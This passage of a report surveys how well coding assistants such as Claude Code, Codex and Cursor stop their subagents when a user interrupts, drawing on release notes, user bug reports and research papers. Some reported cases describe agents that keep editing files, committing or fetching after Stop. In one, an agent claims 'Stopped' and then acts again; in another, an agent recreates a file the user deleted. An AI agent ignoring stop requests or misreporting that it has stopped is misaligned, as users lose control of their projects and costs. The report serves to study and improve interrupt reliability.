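The release of 25 February also changed what happens after a mass stop. According to *v2.1.53* (2026), Claude Code had been sending a separate notice for each killed agent, and now sends one for all of them. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but the problem with separate notices is easy to see. Each one is a new message for the main agent to process. If a user kills 20 subagents and the main agent responds to every notice separately, it reads its whole conversation 20 times. With a conversation of 50,000 tokens, that comes to:

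20 notices × 50,000 tokens = 1,000,000 tokens

One combined notice needs only 50,000. The saving would be smaller if Claude Code delivered several notices together, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. But cost may not have been the main concern, because each separate notice also gives the main agent another chance to start a replacement.

The second half of the entry supports this reading. Before the fix, Ctrl+F didn't properly clear the command queue, so queued commands could still run after the user killed the agents. Both changes make it less likely that stopping everything starts new work.

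### Comparable entries for Codex and Cursor

Codex has had several of the same kinds of fault, though many are easier to find in its code changes than in its release notes. Interrupted turns could resume, and the code reviewer missed an interrupt during startup, much as Claude Code lost an early Esc. The v0.106.0 entry mentions a fix to Ctrl+C for subagents but doesn't describe the fault. In change #14602, by contrast, OpenAI deliberately made an interrupt stop less than before.

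Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.150.0*, explains why Codex's Stop hook used to miss interrupted turns. When the user cancelled a turn with Esc, Codex exited the function that runs the turn through a separate path for aborted work, which skipped the code that calls the stop hooks. Programs that relied on these hooks, such as notification services and build-status tools, had no reliable signal that the turn had ended. A dashboard built on them could have shown the agent as working long after the user stopped it. The Interrupt hook now provides that signal for the main agent's turns.

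This kind of mistake is easy to make in any harness. Developers write cleanup and reporting code for the normal end of a turn and test it constantly, because most turns end normally. An interrupt follows a different code path, so developers have to add each cleanup and reporting step there too.

Cursor's release notes contain fewer such entries. Version 2.5 fixed subagents that kept running after their parent ended, another case of a stop failing to reach its target. A later fix was for a reporting error, in which Cursor counted stopped subagents as finished.

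These numbers don't show that Cursor or Codex is more reliable than Claude Code. Anthropic lists dozens of small fixes for a single release, including faults that probably affected few people, while another vendor might cover the same work in one line or leave it out. Claude Code also runs in terminals, editors, the cloud and background sessions, so a stop can fail in many places. Even Anthropic's list may be missing interrupt fixes, because its notes for more than ten releases between June and October contain only the line "Bug fixes and reliability improvements".

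## What users report when they try to stop subagents

Bug reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several problems with stopping subagents. Some users complain that a subagent won't stop when it actually finished hours ago, while others see the label "Stopped" on a subagent that is still editing their files. Other reports describe agents that kept working after the user tried to stop them, and commands that kept running after a stop.

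Most of the detailed reports come from Cursor's forum, where the bug report template has fields for the exact version and the steps to reproduce the bug, and staff often reply. Cursor therefore appears more often below than its rivals, but this doesn't mean it is less reliable.

### Finished subagents that still show as working

In *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*, a user of Cursor 3.12.17 (17 July 2026 build) describes a planning session in which the main agent started three subagents to explore the code. All three finished, and the main agent used their results to write a plan and carry it out. About two hours later, the panel still listed "3 Working". Neither Stop All nor the close button had any effect. The subagents' transcripts on the user's disk all ended with an entry recording success.

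On 23 July, another user reported the same fault in version 3.12.30, with "10 Working" in the panel. Some of those subagents had installed packages or written documentation earlier that day. The user resumed the stuck agents and told them to confirm that they were done and exit. They did, but their entries could remain despite the extra model calls. Only starting a new chat helped this user. The first user could clear the panel by reloading the window, but a third found that this didn't work reliably.

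Stop All probably failed because the agents were already gone. If Cursor removes a row only when its agent reports that it has ended, the rows for these agents will stay indefinitely.

An interrupt can itself create a subagent row that users can't stop or dismiss. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, a user of Cursor 3.9.8 reported interrupting a background subagent by sending a new message. The subagent's row was still there after a full restart of Cursor. Staff replied that Cursor's developers had encountered the same bug the week before.

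Staff gave a similar explanation in *CLI: GPT-5.6 Sol starts tons of tasks, and they never finish*, which concerns the terminal tool. After an overnight run in August 2026, the user found about 40 tasks listed, most of which looked stalled. According to staff, the subagents had most likely finished, and the rows were placeholders from calls that were interrupted or retried midway. The kill shortcut and `/clear` don't remove these rows, so the user has to restart the session.

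GitHub's Copilot CLI, a terminal assistant, can also show a stale status. If a background agent finishes while a user has its detailed view open, the view keeps showing "thinking..." with a running timer, as outwebbed reports in *Focused agent details view shows stale state after agent completes*. Pressing Escape returns to the task list, which correctly shows the agent as completed, so the user could easily conclude that Escape had stopped it.

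*Codex Subagents Stuck on Working*, a troubleshooting guide from the company Aident, describes subagent cards in the Codex desktop app that stayed on screen after Codex no longer had a live subagent for them. Aident advises against deleting Codex's saved state or resuming a finished subagent just to refresh its card, since either could turn a cosmetic problem into a real one.

### Running subagents that show as stopped

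*Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state* describes the opposite error. The first post reports that in Cursor 3.14.7 (30 July 2026 build), new subagents went straight to "Stopped" while the main agent displayed "Waiting for subagent". Staff replied that the label is usually just a display issue and that the subagent is still running. They advised users not to interrupt, because the main agent might then start a duplicate.

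A user of version 3.17 had evidence for this explanation. Git kept showing new files, and the user's hooks recorded tool calls from the supposedly stopped subagent. But the main agent never received the result and waited until the user interrupted it. Staff later treated the wrong label and the endless wait as separate faults. The label is mostly cosmetic, but the wait blocks work and is most common with background subagents. Some users got rid of the label by removing their own hook that ran whenever a subagent started. Another user still had the problem in version 3.21.13.

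For a user who wants to halt work, a false "Stopped" status is worse than a false "Working" status. A user who sees a finished subagent listed as working may waste time trying to stop it, but the subagent is no longer changing the project. When a running subagent is listed as stopped, the user has no reason to check further and may start repairing files that the subagent is still editing, as in the invented example.

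Users also can't check on the subagent by clicking on it, because the tab that opens shows only "Loading Chat", which staff say is normal during a run. Staff advise against interrupting, which is sensible for users who want the result. A user who wants the work to end can instead stop the main agent, which also stops its subagents according to Cursor's release notes, and then watch the files for further changes.

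*Subagents false complete* (Artemonim, May 2026) reports that Cursor 3.3.8 could mark a running subagent as completed once the user had opened it. Staff reproduced the fault and recommended trusting the subagent's own view, but that doesn't help when the view won't load. *Subagents and nested subagents disappear from chat pane but still running* (kkanaka1, May 2026) reports that long-running subagents could vanish from the chat pane in version 3.4.20 while files kept changing in the source control tab. Staff later mentioned significant improvements in this area and asked whether the problem persisted, but kkanaka1 hadn't tested a newer version.

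### Agents that carried on after a stop

*Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat* is the clearest case of both typed requests and stop buttons failing. In late December 2025, a user of Cursor 2.3.9 asked an agent to troubleshoot a Docker container (an isolated environment for running software). The user typed several requests to stop, then pressed the stop and cancel buttons, but the agent kept restarting things in the terminal. A staff member noted that the agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and then immediately begun checking for Python cache files, and called this a critical bug.

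An agent's statement that it has stopped is poor evidence that it has, because the model can write this and then immediately request another tool call. The harness will run that call unless something has ended the loop.

After updating to 2.3.10, the user reported that the fault hadn't returned, but a later post described it on Linux with 2.3.18. The forum closed the thread automatically before any staff member announced a fix. In *Cursor won't stop sometimes*, another user complained that the agent paused after they pressed Stop repeatedly, then started changing files again. The staff reply linked to the Docker case and called it a known issue that the team was working on. Neither user mentions subagents, so in these cases the stop failed even with a single agent.

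In *Stopped Chats Continue to Use Tokens and Try to Access Resources*, Hepworth (2026) describes pressing Stop on a task in Cursor 2.4.27 after seeing that it was using a more expensive model than intended. The chat returned to its initial state, and the usage page showed about 20,000 tokens. Some time later, new attempts to fetch websites appeared in the chat, and usage had reached about 600,000 tokens. Hepworth then sent "stop" to a different model in the same chat, and usage stopped growing, though Hepworth couldn't tell whether the message was the reason.

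Usage figures can lag, so a few thousand of those tokens may date from before the stop, but a lag can't explain the new web requests. It happened again on 6 February, and usage kept growing even after Hepworth closed the chat's tab. The stopped run used more tokens than a later run that completed the task with about 350,000. Hepworth suspects that the stopped agent had lost access to the project's files and was looking for a way around that.

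Staff agreed at the time that Stop should end execution and "not just reset the UI". They later reported some changes to Stop in version 2.6.22, but in May they still had no progress on the original fault. They closed the thread because recent updates "would have likely addressed this", but did not confirm that they had found and fixed the cause. Meanwhile, a user of 2.6.22 wrote that the chat went quiet after Stop, but the agent kept editing files and running commands until the user closed Cursor completely.

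*Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, a user's post from June 2026, reports that an agent in version 3.7.19 edited files and committed code after being stopped. Staff explained that Stop ends the current turn, but a command already running can continue until it finishes. They recommended requiring approval for each command, which would prevent unapproved commits.

That explanation accounts for a single late edit or commit, but not for everything in the report. The user deleted a file and the agent recreated it. After the user deleted it again, it returned twice more, the last time after the user had archived the chat. One leftover command could do this only if it ran repeatedly, as a file watcher does. Staff found that the two requests the user identified had "completed normally" on their side, and asked for a screen recording because their logs don't record what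 happens on the user's machine.

A stop can also fail while the agent is waiting for permission. In *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command no longer stops agent!*, a user reports that Stop used to work reliably at that point, but that since about version 2.1 or 2.2 they had sometimes clicked it several times and the agent had continued anyway.

*Codex "Stop" works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction* reports that in Codex 0.79.0, Esc stopped the current action, but when the user sent new instructions, the agent went back to the old plan and repeated a step that had run out of memory. ChatGPT wrote the report on the user's behalf, so its theories about the cause deserve little confidence. The symptom is plausible, because OpenAI's developers have fixed a fault of exactly this kind.

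### Commands and helper processes left behind

Stopping an agent sometimes leaves its processes running. On 20 May 2026, someone pressed Stop All in a tool built on Anthropic's Agent SDK while an agent was running a test command that waits for ten minutes. The "1 task" indicator disappeared, but the command kept running for about ten minutes and blocked the agent's inbox, as core-be reports in *fix(executor): propagate Stop All signal to in-flight tool subprocesses*.

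core-be traced this to the SDK, which signalled only the Claude Code process and not the shell commands below it. The proposed fix signals the whole process group and uses force after five seconds. Two reviewers asked for changes because the new tests failed in the project's automated checks. One also pointed out that the Stop All button restarted the whole container and never reached the code in question. That raises a doubt about the diagnosis, since a full restart should have killed the command as well.

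Processes can also pile up when nobody has interrupted anything. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), a user ran Claude Code inside Cursor 2.4.27 on a Mac. Each subagent appeared as a separate process in the system's activity monitor and remained there after finishing, until memory ran out and the program crashed. In the Mac's own terminal, each process ended when its subagent finished. Cursor's staff thought this indicated a bug in how Cursor's terminal manages processes and suggested using the Mac's terminal for now. The comparison supports their explanation, although the user didn't describe a controlled test with the same task in both terminals.

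When Codex started a subagent, it also started a new set of helper programs to connect the subagent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. When the subagent finished its task, Codex ended the subagent's shell processes but left these helpers running, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem*. The leaked helpers kept using memory even though no agent was using them. Someone who saw them in a process list could easily mistake them for a running subagent.

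For one user of Google's Antigravity 2.3.1, the Stop Task and Cancel Task buttons had no visible effect on terminal tasks. *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* describes test runs that still appeared as running after printing a result such as "49 passed in 10.45s". The Mac's activity monitor showed processes named `log` using nearly all the remaining processor time, and the user had to end them by hand. The problem occurred with three different models, so the fault was probably in Antigravity itself. The user's report doesn't mention subagents.

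In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu couldn't find a working stop button in Antigravity. The user typed a request to stop, but Antigravity showed the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet", and the message didn't reach the model until the running command had finished. The reply in the thread recommended restarting the application.

Restarting isn't an option when the agent runs on the vendor's servers. In *I can't find a way to stop agents in Cursor web*, a user reports being unable to stop a web agent or delete it while it was working. The thread closed without an answer from staff. *AI Agent continued running and consuming usage even after closing workspace* describes a similar problem on Replit, a web-based programming service, where charges continued after the user closed the tab. Both users may have overlooked a stop button,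 but that would mean the button was too hard to find.

Cloud agents can also show a stale status. In *Agent session won't terminate*, Jonathan_Edwards reported that Stop did nothing for a cloud agent in Cursor 3.8.11 and that the agent kept using up the allowance. Staff believed the agent had finished and only the window was out of date, and they told the user to check the agent's actual status on Cursor's web page for agents. They added that Cursor charges for tokens, not machine time, so a finished agent should cost nothing. The thread doesn't include usage figures that would settle the disagreement.

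### 62 spawn entries and 15 close entries in Codex

Codex issue #14866, from March 2026, concerns subagents stuck "awaiting instruction". *Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the session logs contained 62 `spawn_agent` entries but only 15 `close_agent` entries, and describes this as a strong signal of a resource leak.

The difference of 47 may include subagents that had finished normally, not just ones that were still running. OpenAI lists stopping a running subagent and closing a completed thread as separate requests. *root agent prompt*, a copy of instructions for a Codex main agent, makes the model responsible for closing agents that are "complete, stuck, or no longer relevant". If the model doesn't close a subagent that finished normally, that subagent has no close entry.

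The limit on open threads is another reason to doubt the larger reading. Finished subagents count toward this limit until the main agent closes them, as a user's experience in *Sub Agent Limit Bug* suggests. The main agent had reported the old subagents as gone, but then hit the limit when it tried to start a fourth worker and had to clear them out first. If the logs in #14866 came from one session with the default limit of six, no more than six of the 47 could have been open at once:

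62 spawned − 15 closed − 6 open = 41

At least 41 would then have failed to start or ended in some other way, for example because Codex closed their parent. Vaughan names the thread limit as one cause of the stuck subagents, so many of the 62 entries may be failed attempts.

The gap suggests that the main agent was bad at cleaning up after its subagents. To show that any of them were still running, someone would have to match each spawn entry to a thread and find tool calls in that thread after the subagent should have stopped.

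### Interrupts that stop too little or too much

Users make two opposite complaints about interrupts in a session with subagents. Some want to stop every subagent but find that the subagents keep running, while others lose subagents they wanted to keep. The evidence for the first complaint is better, though still limited.

SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* summarizes Claude Code issue #19045. According to the summary, subagent processes kept running after the main session ended, whether through Ctrl+C, a crash or a normal exit. The page is weak evidence because it attributes the fault to a different product, OpenClaw. Its suggested fix kills every process whose command line contains "claude" followed by "--resume", which could include a session the user had resumed on purpose.

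*Background agents* (kumaakh, April 2026) describes a setup in which a coordinating agent directs several coding sessions. One background agent misbehaved and sent the same session several tasks. The coordinator killed the sessions while the background agent was still waiting for their replies. When its calls failed, the background agent could treat the failures as errors and resend the work. In a setup like this, it is safer to stop the background agent before the sessions it sends work to.

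kumaakh blamed Claude Code for having no way to cancel a background agent. That can't have been true for a person at the keyboard, because Claude Code had had a stop-all command since February. It may have been true for the coordinating agent in this setup. kumaakh's interim advice was to limit the number of turns and to tell each agent in its prompt to give up after a few retries, which is a stop by request written in advance.

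The closest documented case of the opposite complaint prompted friel-openai's change to Codex, but it concerns background shells, not subagents. Cognition gives a similar reason for putting Devin's subagents on hold, but it is arguing as a vendor, not reporting a user's experience.

Reports of subagents that keep running after Stop outnumber reports of lost subagents, but this doesn't prove that few users want their subagents to survive. Unexpected edits or charges from a subagent that keeps running give a user a much stronger reason to report a bug than losing a subagent does. A user who loses one after pressing Stop has seen the button do what its name suggests, and may blame themselves.

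No user in these threads reports that a late result restarted a job they had interrupted, but Cursor has a mechanism that could cause this. In *Error resuming chat after long background Shell finishes*, a user of Cursor 3.12.17 relied on the main agent resuming automatically when a background command finished, and complains that it did so after short commands but not after a long one. The same automatic resumption would be unwelcome if the user had pressed Stop while the command was running.

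A late result from a background subagent probably doesn't explain why the agent in *Cursor won't stop sometimes* started again after a pause, because that report probably dates from around January 2026, before Cursor introduced background subagents. For Codex, jif-oai considered unwanted restarts likely enough to guard against them in a change to interrupted subagents, but didn't cite a case.

### Checking whether an agent has really stopped

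These reports can show that a fault occurred, but not how often, because people rarely post when Stop works. Many reports lack logs, and some describe versions that Cursor has since replaced dozens of times. Newer versions may still have these faults. The user with three finished subagents in July pointed to earlier reports of the same fault, which Cursor had marked as fixed in version 3.2.11. Forums close threads automatically, so a closed thread may describe a fault that still exists.

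Because a user's bug report gave exact steps, Traut was able to reproduce a hang in Codex's code review and found two causes. The review subagent missed the interrupt, and Codex could wait forever for its own app server when the user tried to quit. The second problem made Ctrl+C look broken even though Codex had received it.

The most common doubt is whether the agent is running or only appears to be. Evidence from outside the status panel can usually resolve it:

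| Evidence | Sign that work continues | How it can mislead |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The subagent's transcript | New tool calls after the stop | It may stay unchanged during a long command or model reply |
| The system's process list | The command is still running | It may not show an agent that is only waiting for the model |
| The project's files | New changes | Another agent, a file watcher or the user may have made them |
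| The usage page | The token count keeps rising | Figures can arrive late or be wrong |

Cursor stores subagent transcripts in an `agent-transcripts` folder under `~/.cursor/projects`. An entry marked `turn_ended` at the end of a transcript means the subagent's run is over. If the entry also says "success", that doesn't prove the subagent completed its task, since the interrupted subagent in the "Zombie" thread had such an entry too. A transcript with no new entries and no end marker doesn't show whether the run is over, so it's worth checking again a few minutes later.

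A process list shows whether a shell command is still running after a user tries to stop it. In *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, from September 2025, a user asked Cursor 1.6.45 to run `sleep 300`, which does nothing for five minutes. The user saved the output of `pstree`, which shows which program started each process, before and after pressing Stop. The command was still listed afterward, but under the system's own process manager instead of Cursor. The fault was still present in 1.7.17. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes, leaving orphaned high-CPU processes* describes a similar problem on Windows, where Cursor can run commands in a built-in Linux system. After closing Cursor, the user ran `ps aux` and found leftover test runs.

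The same test can cover subagents with a small change. The user asks for a background subagent that runs `sleep 300` and then creates an empty file in a separate tool call. Once the command appears in the process list, the user presses the key they want to test. If the command disappears and the file never appears, both the command and the subagent have stopped. If the command remains but the file never appears, the subagent has stopped and left a process behind. If the file appears, the subagent kept running, whatever the panel showed.

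The waiting and the writing need separate tool calls, because if one shell command did both, a leftover shell could create the file without any agent. In Claude Code, a short waiting script is a better choice than `sleep`, which the program handles differently from other commands that reach their time limit.

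## What research papers measure and propose

Researchers have measured how often users interrupt agents in thousands of real coding sessions, a rate that bug reports can't show. They have also tested how well agents follow a correction halfway through a task. Others have published designs for stopping or replacing agents that are detailed enough to compare.

### How often users interrupt

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of coding session logs from open-source developers who agreed to publish them. It first came out in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and most of the others from tools such as Codex, Cursor and Copilot CLI.

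In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The average session in the dataset has about 13 prompts, so that rate would mean roughly one interrupt for every two sessions. The rate stayed fairly stable from January to September.

Baumann and colleagues don't formally define a "hard interruption", but they count a turn as one if its log contains a marker showing that the user cut it off. They contrast this with pushback, where the user lets the turn end and then corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. Pushback was ten times as common, at about 46% of prompts. If a user presses Esc while only subagents are working, the main agent has no turn to cut off, so the count of hard interruptions probably leaves out such cases.

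Most turns are too short for an interrupt to matter much. Half last about 20 seconds or less, and 90% end within a minute and a half. Turns where the main agent waits for subagents are presumably longer, and users may interrupt them more often than the average turn.

Many interrupts come just after the agent has finished planning. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one that ends Claude Code's planning mode, about 100 times that call's share of all tool calls. Some of these users may have declined the plan when Claude Code asked for approval. Either way, few subagents would have started editing files by then, so stopping everything would lose little work.

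The paper has no figures on what users do after an interrupt. In one example, a user asked for an update to a README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Among the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, a common failure was an interrupt that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. The dataset probably contains too few of these sessions, because it has no log of a session if the user abandoned all of the agent's work. It therefore can't be used to estimate *p*, the probability in the invented example that a user who interrupts wants everything stopped.

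SWE-chat could still help show whether background subagents stop when a user interrupts. It includes subagents' transcripts where the coding assistant makes them available, and in 48% of Claude Code sessions the main agent delegated at least one task. A researcher could look for subagent tool calls made after an interrupt, and could compare sessions from before and after 1 July, when Claude Code began running subagents in the background by default. Baumann and colleagues don't report such an analysis. The results would mainly describe early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from one repository, owned by the company that makes the logging tool.

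### How well agents follow a correction

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how agents respond when a user changes a request partway through. They used 165 web tasks on sites such as an online shop, a forum and a map, and studied three kinds of interruption:

- **Addition:** the user adds a requirement, such as a price limit in a search for a jacket.
- **Revision:** the user corrects a mistake, such as the wrong size.
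- **Retraction:** the user drops a requirement, such as a particular color.

For each task, the agent first carried out the original request without interruption. Zou and colleagues then replayed that run up to 60% of its length, inserted the user's new message and let the agent continue. They judged both runs against the user's final request, so the uninterrupted runs show how often an agent would have satisfied it without hearing about the change.

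These are the results for additions. The percentages follow from the paper's counts of successful tasks, and the last column compares the average output of the two runs:

| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message | Extra output tokens |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 1,699 |
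| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 186 |
| Qwen3 (the paper's text and table name different versions) | 8% | 27% | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 89 |

Every model did much better with the message, but even the best failed 45% of the tasks. The uninterrupted runs never received the extra requirement, so they don't show how many of these failures would have happened if the user had given the full request at the start.

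The agents usually adapted quickly or not at all, and success rates leveled off after about ten further actions. The average number of actions changed by less than one, so the extra tokens came mainly from the text the models wrote. The increase was often largest when the agent failed anyway. On tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message, the interrupted runs used about 2,600 more tokens.

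In this study, an interruption is only a message that cancels nothing, and the agent keeps all its progress. The results therefore apply to just one part of the problem in a coding assistant, which is whether the main agent changes course after reading a correction. They don't show whether the correction would reach any subagents, because each test had only one agent. The study also includes no case where the user wants to abandon the task completely. All six models are from 2025, and newer ones may follow corrections better.

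The uninterrupted runs still give a rough idea of what happens when a subagent keeps working from old instructions. Without the user's message, most models almost never satisfied the new request after a revision, but they did much better after a retraction. This suggests that a subagent's remaining work is mostly wasted if the user has corrected a mistake, but may still be useful if the user has only dropped a requirement. The first story in the invented example, where the whole plan rests on a misunderstanding, is closest to a revision.

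### Sema Code's shared abort signal

In *Sema Code*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an open coding agent that developers can build into other products. They designed it so that one signal stops the main agent and all its subagents. Each subagent has its own conversation history and tool results, and shares only an "abort controller" with the main agent. The whole session uses one abort controller, which works like the cancellation token in .NET.

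Subagents in Sema Code can't start their own subagents because they don't have the tool for it. Wang and colleagues chose this limit to control context and compute use. It also makes stopping simpler, since an interrupt has to reach only one layer of subagents.

What happens after an interrupt depends on how far the agent has got:

1. If the model has requested tool calls but none has started, Sema Code records them all as cancelled. Without these records, later requests to the model could fail.
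2. If a tool is about to start, Sema Code skips it.
3. If a tool is running, Sema Code distinguishes an interrupt from a user's refusal to allow the action. It keeps a refusal in the conversation history, so the model can take it into account later.
4. If the tools have finished, Sema Code clears any unfinished results and ends the loop before it queries the model again.

Background work may be an exception. Sema Code has a background manager for long-running commands and agents, and a command that exceeds its time limit moves to this manager instead of stopping. When a background task finishes, a notification wakes the main agent. The paper doesn't specify whether the abort signal reaches the background manager. If the signal doesn't, a task could finish after the interrupt and restart the main agent, as in the third policy from the invented example.

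Wang and colleagues used the same engine for a VS Code extension and for a service that connects agents to chat apps such as Telegram. Neither product required changes to the engine, which supports their claim that developers can reuse it. They report no test of the interrupt, so its speed and reliability in stopping the subagents are unknown.

### Versioned execution

*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is about the server that runs the language model, one layer below the harness. When a harness cancels a request, some of the model's output may already be waiting for delivery. In 18 trials with vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, 170 tokens arrived after the request had ended. That is about nine tokens per trial, which could be enough to complete a tool call.

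Their system, RETIRE, gives each run of the model a version number and delivers output only from the current version. The harness decides which requests belong together, so it could put the main agent and its subagents in one group. When the user changes the plan, the harness sends the server a replacement, and the server goes through five steps:

1. It makes the new version current and from then on rejects output from the old one.
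2. It stops starting new work for the old version and brings work in progress to a safe stopping point.
3. It compares the old and new prompts to find out how much of the beginning they share.
4. It starts the new version, reusing the computation for that shared part.
5. It frees the rest of the old version's memory while the new version runs.

The reuse is possible because a server stores intermediate results as the model processes a prompt. In a coding session, the old and new prompts often begin with the same project files and conversation. Without reuse, the model would have to process that shared text again.

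In one test with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, RETIRE cut the median wait for the new version's first token from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds. The median reduction across paired trials was 17.1%. Rejecting the old work early cut the wait by 5.6% by itself, and reusing computation cut it by 10.3%. A user would hardly notice the difference, which was less than a fifth of a second.

The benefit is much larger when interrupts come in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues took a month of recorded coding-agent activity, in which 751 interrupted turns led to new tasks, and replayed the two busiest minutes, which contained 24 interrupts in three bursts. The replay used the real timing but artificial prompts, and two minutes with that many interrupts are far from typical.

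| Result of the replay | Ordinary cancellation | RETIRE |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Outdated tokens delivered | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final versions that made progress | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Useful tokens per second | 9.77 | 54.0 |
| Median wait for the first token | 87 seconds, counting only the three that made progress | 0.4 seconds |

With ordinary cancellation, up to 22 outdated runs were still using the server at once, leaving little capacity for the current ones. When the user didn't interrupt the agent, RETIRE's checks slowed the model's output by about 1%.

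RETIRE controls only the model's output and stored computation. Zhang and colleagues leave the harness to handle actions outside the server, such as file edits and shell commands. Whoever runs the model has to install RETIRE, so people who use a vendor's hosted models can't add it themselves.

### Cancellation in Multi-Agent Computer Use

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system for tasks in web browsers and desktop programs. A manager model divides the task into steps, records which steps depend on others, and assigns the steps to subagents called workers. Up to four workers run at once in the main experiments, each in its own virtual machine, so they can't overwrite each other's files.

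The manager can add, change or cancel steps as results come in. It also checks on running workers and can stop one that seems stuck. The system then kills the worker's process and puts a cancellation marker in place of its result. Later steps that depend on that result can still run, and they receive the marker instead. To retry the step, the manager can start a new worker from the state the cancelled one had reached.

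The manager makes these decisions itself, and the paper doesn't cover a user pressing a stop key. A coding assistant could still use the same method after an interrupt by having ordinary code cancel every running step.

Koh and colleagues compared the full system with a single agent on four sets of tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager and a smaller Qwen model for the workers:

| Set of tasks | Success, single agent | Success, multi-agent | Median time, single agent | Median time, multi-agent |
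| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 48.5% | 27 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 55.6% | 19 minutes | 34 minutes |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 29.5% | 39 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 34.0% | 162 minutes | 110 minutes |

In a smaller test with 36 tasks, success rose from 25% with no planning to 58% when the manager could revise its plan up to ten times. These revisions included cancelling, adding and rewriting steps, so the experiments support changing the plan during a task but do not show how much cancellation contributed.

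### The invented example in each design

None of the papers tests a case like the invented example, so the outcomes in the table are inferred from the papers' designs. The table assumes that the user wants everything stopped at minute 2, that the harness using RETIRE groups B and C with the main agent, and that the manager in Multi-Agent Computer Use cancels both workers.

| | Sema Code | Versioned execution | Multi-Agent Computer Use |
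| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| B's edits before the interrupt | Stay in the user's project | Stay in the user's project | Stay in B's virtual machine |
| B's edits after the interrupt | None, except perhaps one already in progress | None, except any that the harness has already received | None |
| C's test command | Unclear, especially if it has moved to the background | Keeps running unless the harness kills it | May keep running, but only in C's virtual machine |
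| C's result | Lost | The server rejects C's report | A cancellation marker takes its place |

Multi-Agent Computer Use protects the user's files best, because B never edits them directly. Files leave a worker's virtual machine only if the manager saves them. Cursor offers a weaker form of this protection when each subagent works in its own copy of the project. In the other two designs, the user may have to repair B's half-finished changes. The one-click rollback in Sema Code's VS Code extension could make this easier.

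With versioned execution, if B's model requested an edit just before minute 2, the harness may already have the complete request. RETIRE can't take it back, so the harness has to check for an interrupt again before it changes the file.

C's tests could also finish after the interrupt. If the harness then passes their output to C's old run, the server won't deliver the report that C's model writes, so a late result from C can't restart the abandoned plan. But if the harness left C out of the group, C's report would arrive as usual. Sending one signal to every agent, as Sema Code does, avoids that mistake.

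A cancellation marker gives the main agent a signal that it can stop waiting for C, which a main agent in Codex lacks after a subagent is interrupted. But dependent steps can then run without the result they need. If the next step is to publish the new login page, the model has to detect that C's tests never finished and skip that step.

In the second story, the user wants to keep the work of B and C. Sema Code's shared signal would stop both, and the paper describes no way to resume them. A harness using RETIRE could replace only the main agent's run, and the manager in Multi-Agent Computer Use could leave the two workers running.

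### Tests of whether a stop works

A brief search of research preprints found no 2026 experiment testing whether interrupting a commercial coding assistant stops its subagents, though there may be one elsewhere. Two papers report related tests on other software.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In the cancellation test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was still working and checked whether the tool's action took place anyway. It did in all five Python frameworks when the tool ran on a separate thread, even though the program had already reported the cancellation. In three of the five, Khan also tried a tool that Python can interrupt, and its action did not take place.

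In the sixth framework, LangGraph.js, which runs on Node.js, the action took place after the cancellation even with the second kind of tool. Sema Code's interrupt is therefore worth testing, since it also runs on Node.js and relies on an abort signal. Its checks should prevent the next tool call, but a call already in progress might still finish. Khan's tests didn't involve subagents or coding assistants, so they show only that this kind of fault is common in related software.

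Khan also built a separate program that must approve each outside action before it happens and refuses any from a cancelled run. This program could cover the file edits that RETIRE leaves to the harness, but only if every tool sends its actions through it.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, comes closest to a direct test. Joshi built a desktop harness called Crewroom and tested it mostly with a program that replaces the model and sends prewritten replies, which makes the tests repeatable. In Crewroom, subagents stop when the user stops the chat. But in the mode that handles a single prompt, a shell command kept running after Ctrl+C in all three trials. In the same mode, a command with a three-second time limit kept running after Crewroom reported a timeout, and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

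Joshi, who developed Crewroom, assessed it with no second person to check the results. Of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist for harnesses, Crewroom met 11 and failed 14, and Joshi didn't test the other five. Given that many reported failures, Joshi was probably not trying to flatter the product. Joshi also tried ten other harnesses by hand but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether they include Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

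Joshi's method could work for any commercial assistant that lets users connect their own model server. The server's prewritten replies would make the main agent start two background subagents and give each a long series of short commands. The tester would then press Esc and watch the server. A subagent has to send the model a request after every command, so continued requests from either subagent would show that the interrupt hadn't stopped it.
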